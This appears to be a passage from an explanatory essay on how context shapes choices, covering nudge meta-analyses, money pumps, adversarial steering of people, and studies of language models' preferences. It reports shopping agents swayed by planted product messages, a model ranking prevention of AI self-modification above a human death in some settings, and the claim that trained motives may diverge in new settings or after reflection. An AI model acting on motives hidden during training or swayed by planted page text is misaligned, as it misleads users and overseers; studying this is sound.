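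In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined 447 estimates of the effect of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. If that is right, the average person who receives a nudge does more of what it encourages than about two-thirds of people who don't receive one. But researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, so an average of published results can be too high. Mertens and colleagues judged this bias to be moderate.

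Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged publication bias in nudging research to be severe. They reanalyzed the data with a method that averages over several models, each with different assumptions about which results go unpublished. Their table divides nudges into three groups: "information", which includes telling people what others do; "structure", which includes defaults; and "assistance", which includes reminders.

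| Type of nudge | Uncorrected effect | Corrected effect | Corrected, most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title overstates these results. The most precise estimates gave weak evidence that nudges work on average, and the evidence on structure was inconclusive. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a good deal, so some nudges may work even if the average effect is close to zero.

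Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the low average depends on the correction methods' assumption that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a bell curve centred near zero would mean that many negative effects went unpublished. But the same data could arise if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones.

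This is a good reason to doubt that the average is exactly zero. Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These figures are less helpful to someone choosing a nudge, because she wouldn't know in advance whether its effect was positive. The positive effects would also have a positive average even if true effects were spread evenly around zero.

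Trials that nobody selected for their results are better evidence. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which run nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges increased take-up of the encouraged behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, or 8.0%. In trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, or 33.4%. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference, and that the types of nudge tested explain most of the rest.

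An increase of 1.4 percentage points can still be worthwhile. If a government is already sending a million letters, better wording could bring in another 14,000 responses at almost no extra cost. But there is little reason to expect most nudges to transform behaviour.

Newer reviews of particular topics are no more encouraging. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found a small benefit across 89 studies that told people about others' health behaviour, but the benefit disappeared after correction for publication bias. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about climate interventions in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. A meta-analysis by Irsova also puts the corrected effect of financial incentives on performance in field experiments at zero or close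 to it.

According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, whether a nudge works depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours. It doesn't depend on whether they decide quickly or carefully, or on whether anyone tells them about the nudge. This suggests that successful nudges often help people act on a motive they already have, and that designers can't count on nudges to create a new one.

### Taking money from an inconsistent chooser

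Someone whose preference changes with the menu might pay repeatedly for nothing. Suppose a tenant in flat B prefers flat A when she sees a decoy for A, but prefers B when she sees a decoy for B, and will pay 1 each time to move to the flat she prefers. If she sees a decoy for A and then a decoy for B, she pays 2 in total and ends up back in flat B.

| Offer | Decoy on show | Swap | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
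| First | A's | B for A | 1 |
| Second | B's | A for B | 2 |
| Third | A's | B for A | 3 |
| Fourth | B's | A for B | 4 |

After ten offers she has paid 10 and is back in flat B. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

The landlord needs a lot of control to run this scheme. He must have both flats to offer, choose which decoy she sees each time, and keep her from seeing both decoys together or consulting another landlord. She must also value each switch at more than the fee. An online shop may have much of this control over what a customer sees, but few sellers will take back what they have sold.

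Real decoys would also make a weak money pump. In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, people picked the target over the competitor about 60% of the time. A tenant who did the same and ignored a tiny fee for swapping would swap on about 60 of 100 offers. But a tenant whose preference varied at random would swap on about 50, so the decoys would earn the landlord only about ten extra fees.

Foresight gives the tenant some protection. Suppose she knows that there will be exactly ten offers and that the landlord will always show the decoy for the flat she doesn't have. At the tenth offer, she will pay to swap. At the ninth, she can see that if she swaps now, she will swap back at the tenth and end up in her current flat, 2 poorer. If she refuses, she will get the flat she now prefers at the tenth offer and pay only 1. So she refuses the ninth offer and, by the same reasoning, all the earlier ones,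 and pays 1 in total.

This requires her to know how the landlord will respond and when he will stop. A simpler defence is to refuse to pay for anything she has already given up. This also limits her loss to 1, though it could stop her from moving back to flat B even if she later took a job nearby.

Neither defence helps much against a single sale. An estate agent who earns more from flat A only has to show the buyer its decoy once. Inconsistent preferences probably cost people more through single sales like this than through a long series of swaps.

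### Adversaries that learn

In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan showed that a computer program could learn to steer people over a series of choices. They first trained a neural network to predict what people would do in a task. They then had a second program, the adversary, practise steering the network before they tested the adversary on people.

In one task, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. An adversary tried to steer them towards one square, the target, by deciding before each choice whether each square would give a reward. It had to assign each square 25 rewards over 100 choices, so neither was better overall. People still chose the target about 70% of the time. The adversary tended to assign rewards to the target early on, and to the other square when people were unlikely to choose it.

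In the second task, people had to press a key for one shape and not for another. The adversary chose the order of the shapes and caused about a quarter more mistakes. In the third, an investment game, people decided how much money to entrust to the adversary. Depending on the goal the researchers set, it learned either to keep as much as possible or to make the players' earnings more equal.

The adversary could steer people's choices without changing what they wanted. In the first task, people presumably wanted rewards throughout, but the adversary controlled what they learned about where to find them. Someone with perfectly consistent preferences, whom no money pump could exploit, could still be vulnerable to this kind of steering. The adversary needed data on how people behave in the task and control over what happened after each choice.

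### Committing oneself in advance

People can also steer their own behaviour through precommitment, which means limiting their later choices or making some of them less attractive. For example, a man who expects to be tempted inside a bar may stay out of it. He treats the motive he expects to have there as fixed and arranges things so that it can't affect what he does.

In the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting, when the $50 was still ten days away, the woman valued the later $80 about $3.30 more than the $50. At that point, she would have paid up to about $3.30 to make sure she couldn't take the $50.

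In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a way to commit to quitting. Smokers could deposit money for six months and lose it if a urine test then showed that they had smoked. Only 11% signed up, but the whole group that received the offer was about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a group that didn't. The difference remained in a surprise test after a year, when money was no longer at stake. So the incentive doesn't seem to have crowded out the wish to quit, perhaps because the smokers had chosen it themselves.

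Precommitment has risks too. Circumstances may change, and a person may commit herself when she is in a poor state to decide, like the office workers who chose the following week's snacks while hungry. An easier method for a renter who worries about decoys is to write down, before she sees any flats, how much extra rent she would pay to save ten minutes of travel, and then use that figure to compare them.

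### What the five views recommend

Suppose a canteen manager wants more diners to choose fruit over dessert. The five views suggest different things for her to try.

| View | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Stable preferences | Make the fruit cheaper, better or easier to reach, and tell diners truthfully how good it is |
| Constructed preferences | Ask diners what they want in several ways, and don't rely on an answer that changes with the question |
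| Selected reasons | Remind diners of their health when they choose, and avoid a dessert fee that makes the choice seem purely a matter of money |
| Comparison | Choose carefully what to put next to the fruit, and test different orders |
| State and cues | Take orders before diners are hungry, and keep the dessert trolley out of sight |

These recommendations can conflict. If diners' preferences depend on comparison, putting a bowl of slightly bruised fruit beside the good fruit might cheaply increase sales of the good fruit, although it might also put people off both bowls. If diners have stable preferences and treat the display as information, they may conclude from the bruised fruit that the kitchen is careless.

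The views also differ on how she could tell whether she is serving the diners' interests. If the diners have stable preferences, she can ask what they would choose with good information and plenty of practice. If they construct their preferences as they choose, every answer may depend on how she asks. She could then let them choose the arrangement in advance, for example by voting on whether the trolley should come round, though their votes might also depend on the wording.

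To find out what a change has done, she could make it for a month and then reverse it. If diners go straight back to dessert, the change probably affected only their situation. If they keep choosing fruit, either they have learned something about it or their preferences have changed. She couldn't tell which from their choices alone, as with the late parents.

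## Context dependence in the choices of language models

The effect of context on choices is easier to study in language models than in people. A canteen manager who wants to know whether a change has altered diners' preferences has to make the change, wait and then reverse it. A language model can start each conversation with no memory of the last, so researchers can give it the same choice thousands of times and vary one thing at a time. With some models, they can also inspect the numbers that produce the choice. Language models can help predict what people will choose, but they also make choices of their own, such as which kettle to buy for someone.

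### The case for stable utilities

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued that coherent systems of values emerge in language models as the models get larger. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mazeika's team had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes and then fitted a utility to each outcome.

They used a random-utility model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. An outcome's worth to the chooser varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ, and the chooser takes whichever outcome is worth more at that moment. The probability of choosing A over B is then

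p(A) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If A averages 2, B averages 1 and both have a spread of 1, the chooser takes A about 76% of the time. If A's average rises to 3, that becomes 92%. Luce's rule follows from the same idea with a slightly different distribution of random variation.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities fitted the models' choices well, that coherence increased with scale, and that different models had similar utilities. A good fit was not guaranteed, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and a model whose choices were cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) would fit badly. The results also held when the questions were translated into seven languages, reworded, given new option labels, or preceded by irrelevant text.

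Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates from the utilities. If saving a life has a utility of 6 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 3, the exchange rate is 2. They treated these rates as stable properties of each model.

### Changing the task around the choice

Trhlik and colleagues changed the purpose of the answer, not just the wording of the question. They had five models choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before they answered A or B. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

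In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether choices differed between each pair of settings, and they found significant differences in 37% of the 300 tests. They then ran two controls on one of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B, which had also shown significant differences in 37% of its tests. Changing only the wording produced significant differences in 10% of tests, and changing only the parameter that controls randomness did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance.

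The second experiment repeated the work of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and the shutdown of an AI system. The broad ranking held across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings and an average shift of 2.5 places per outcome. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Outcomes involving animals and human lives moved most, while world events such as nuclear war moved least. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings, preventing AI self-modification came above preventing one death for six of the seven regions when the task was a school essay, for two when it was a video script, and for none in the other settings.

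Exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this gap reflects estimation error, because the highest of five estimates would exceed the lowest even if the true rate never changed. Rates in two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Exchange rates are also sensitive to small changes in utilities close to zero. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, every rate measured against it doubles. This may be why the rates for the most variable tenth of pairs shifted by a factor of 22 or more.

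Even so, the results suggest that a model does not have a single fixed exchange rate, and that a question with no task attached is just another setting. Relative to their own averages, all five models favoured richer countries more when there was no task and poorer countries more in video scripts.

It is less clear that the models' preferences changed. A speechwriter who works for two politicians writes different things for each without changing her own opinions. Similarly, a model writing a video script may choose what it expects the user or the audience to want. Trhlik and colleagues avoided telling the models to play a character, but a video script has to be in the presenter's voice, which is close to playing one. They acknowledge that they can't separate a shift in preferences from a shift in what the model infers about the user. They rightly say that their results show context dependence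 either way, but only a shift in preferences would mean that the model's motives had changed.

### Choosing products for someone else

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a more realistic task. Seventeen models operated a web browser in a mock online shop, looked at two similar products and put the better one in the basket. In some trials, the researchers added a message to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" They ran more than 80,000 trials and also had 30 people make 50 choices each.

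The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's probability of being chosen. Some of the smaller figures may be due to chance.

| Feature of the product | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 Nano | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 62 | 47 | 3 | 5 |
| Lower price | 25 | 33 | −1 | 9 |
| Lower price, equal ratings | 76 | 20 | 1 | Not tested |
| Added message | 13 | 37 | 1 | 10 |
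| Added message, equal ratings and prices | 53 | 56 | 0 | Not tested |
| Seen first | 17 | −9 | 89 | 4 |
| Seen first, equal ratings and prices | −5 | −24 | 93 | Not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models are "strongly biased choosers". This seems too strong for ratings and prices, which are features of the options, not the context. Someone who asks for the better of two similar kettles may be glad to get the one with the higher rating. GPT-5's behaviour also fits a fixed rule of choosing by rating and breaking ties by price. Some of the messages gave relevant information too, such as that a product came with a second one free or was a review site's top pick.

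The order in which a model opens two product pages is a clearer case of context dependence, because it has nothing to do with the products. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product it saw. When ratings and prices were equal, most of the other models were more likely to choose the second.

The researchers then told the models about the user's attitude to expert recommendations. These recommendations had almost no effect on a model's choices if the user didn't trust experts, but the model almost always followed them if the user valued them highly. A constant aim of pleasing the user would produce much the same behavior. The models probably followed the messages in the main experiment at least partly because they had no other information about what the user wanted.

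These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The comparison with people is imprecise because, among the 30 participants, only the effect of the added messages was statistically significant.

### Position matters most when little else does

Before producing a word, a language model scores every word it could produce next. At the standard setting, it then chooses by Luce's rule, with e^score as each word's weight. If the only possible answers are "A" and "B", the difference between their scores measures how strongly the model favours one over the other. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used this measure to study investment choices in 12 models. For models that anyone can download and run, they could read the scores directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

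A typical question offered one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Buchanan and Foster gave seven of the models each pair in both orders. If a model picked whichever option came first both times, or whichever came second, it had chosen by position.

| Type of pair | Choices that position decided |
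|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0 of 1,260 |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
| Both have equal utility for the model | 42% |

A fixed preference plus a bonus for position would produce this pattern. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to the score of whichever option comes first. If A is better than B by 2, A leads by 2.6 when it comes first and by 1.4 when it comes second, so the model chooses A both times. If A is better by only 0.3, it leads by 0.9 when first but trails by 0.3 when second, so the model chooses whichever option comes first. In the data, the bonus also varied with the risk and return of the portfolios.

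Having a model reason before it answers doesn't necessarily reduce the position bonus. When Buchanan and Foster tried this with four models, the bonus grew in three and reversed in the fourth.

A model's choice can also depend mostly on the order of the options when the model fails to use information that should determine the choice. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a small model, Qwen3-4B, $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. With no deadline, its preference stayed the same when they swapped the order of the options. When they specified a deadline of between one and five years, which only the six-month option could meet, the model chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of where it appeared in the question. Changing the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000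 made almost no difference.

The model more likely failed to connect the deadline with the delays than developed a new preference for money that arrives too late. Of the 30 models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models, chose an option that met the deadline at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models did so by following a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

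### Adding an option

A language model turns scores into choices by Luce's rule, so the rule holds within any single menu. Independence of irrelevant alternatives doesn't follow, because the scores can change when the menu does.

Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Eleven of the 12 models ranked portfolios with few or no contradictions, and the other, Claude 4.5 Haiku, contradicted itself in about one test in seven. But in all 12, the third portfolio changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The average result corresponds to a change in those odds by a factor of about 1.2 for the steadiest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and about 15 for the least steady, Gemma 4.

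Context can shift Gemma 4's odds a lot without changing which portfolio it usually picks, because those odds are usually extreme. The same difference in value between two portfolios moves its scores roughly 40 times as much as it moves Llama's. If Gemma 4's odds fall from 3,000:1 to 200:1, it still almost always picks the same portfolio. Llama's steadiness across contexts may be due to weak preferences.

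Training can reduce the effect. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen attitude to risk, and also trained it to keep its odds the same when a worse option appeared. One of the resulting models violated independence less than any of the original 12. It also came close to the intended attitude to risk on portfolios it hadn't seen in training.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a larger test of added options and registered their predictions in advance. They tested Jev, a commercial system that reads a text, such as a message to a bank, and gives a probability to each category on a list. Jev doesn't write text or express preferences, so the test is closer to the experiments in which people judged the areas of rectangles.

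Every kind of added category changed the odds of the right answer against the most likely wrong answer. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed these odds by a factor of about 1.2, after allowing for random variation between identical requests. With 255 categories on the list, the factor was between 2 and 3.

The most informative test added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Under Luce's rule, a paraphrase counts as a new option, so both original answers should lose the same fraction of their support.

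| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| After | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| Luce's rule, if the paraphrase is as strong as the original | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |

The paraphrase took its share of choices almost entirely from the answer it resembled, which is the similarity effect that people show. Rajput and colleagues also rejected the prediction that adding a category similar to the wrong answer would draw choices to the wrong answer. This result is little evidence about the attraction effect, because their categories were similar to the target but not clearly worse in every respect.

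For comparison, Rajput and colleagues tested a system that scores each option separately, and adding an option barely changed its odds. A small language model that was given all the options together shifted more than Jev did. So in these systems, the menu effect seems to depend on processing the options together, as the comparative view would predict. When they asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each category, its scores no longer depended on the list, but it found the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

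### Two accounts of where the motives come from

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, mainly as an account of how people acquire values. When a baby drinks juice and enjoys it, the reward strengthens whatever in the baby's brain led to drinking it. After enough repetitions, the baby has a "shard", a tendency to seek juice that is active mainly in situations like the ones where it formed. Seeing a juice bottle activates the shard, but being in an empty room may not. An adult has many shards, and what she does depends on which are active.

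On this account, a language model could acquire different tendencies from different parts of its training, and a task such as writing a Reddit post would activate only some of them. This resembles Dietrich and List's idea that context changes which properties motivate someone, but it also explains how the link between context and motive arose.

Trhlik and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn different values from different kinds of text, and that the context determines which of these values affect a choice. They argue that the effect comes from this early training rather than from later training in how to behave, because the effect appeared in models from three countries and with different designs. The argument isn't conclusive, since all five models had been through both kinds of training.

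According to the behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen set out in 2025, training strengthens whatever inside a model leads to behaviour that scores well. If two motives lead to the same behaviour throughout training, training cannot favour one over the other because of its effects, and the two may lead to different behaviour only when people use the model in new circumstances.

Suppose developers train a shopping agent in a shop where customers always prefer the higher-rated product. An agent that aims to please the customer would earn the same rewards as one that aims for high ratings. In a shop where sellers buy fake ratings, the first might look for other evidence, while the second would choose the product with the fake ratings. Schwarz's example of coffee that always comes in a red cup has the same structure.

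In shard theory, a new context can activate a different motive. In the shopping example, by contrast, the agent has the same motive in both shops, and the second shop only reveals which motive it was. But Mallen's model also allows for a patchwork of motives that each operate in some contexts, if the patchwork scored well in training. It therefore doesn't predict by itself whether a language model will have one motive or many.

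Mallen adds that a system able to reflect on the motives that training selected may not end up acting on them. An agent that noticed it tried to serve customers in one context and sought good ratings in another might decide that one of these aims was a mistake. Its earlier behaviour would then be a poor guide to what it does after reflecting.

### A changed motive or a changed reading of the task

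A model that ranks outcomes differently in a school essay and a video script may have different motives in the two settings. Or it may have the same motive in both, such as giving the user suitable writing, but a different idea of what is suitable in each.

To test whether a setting changes a model's motives or only its beliefs about what people want, a researcher could ask the model, in each setting, which outcome the user or audience would prefer. The researcher could then calculate how far the model's choices should shift if it simply followed those predictions. Any remaining shift would be evidence of a changed motive, although the model's predictions might be inaccurate. Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer did something similar with shoppers when they calculated how much of a context effect people's beliefs about products could explain.

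Another test is to vary the setting but always state whose preferences the choice should serve, as Cherep and colleagues did with their descriptions of users. If the rankings then agreed, the earlier differences probably came from the model's assumptions about whose preferences mattered. If they still differed, the model's motives might change with the setting, or it might be ignoring the instruction. A harder version would add a second choice that the audience never sees. For instance, a model writing a video script could also have to divide a research budget between saving animals and saving people. A motive activated by the setting should affect both the budget and the script, whereas a judgement about what viewers like to hear should affect only the script.

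Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-4B and found patterns of activity that distinguished short-term from long-term answers. Adding one of these patterns while the model was running multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. If a pattern like this changed between a school essay and a video script, and reversing the change also reversed the choice, that would at least help show where the context takes effect. But the pattern could still represent the model's estimate of what the user wants. The same part of the model also carried information about whether a chain of reasoning was reliable, and the researchers could best read the preference in different layers from those where they could best change it.
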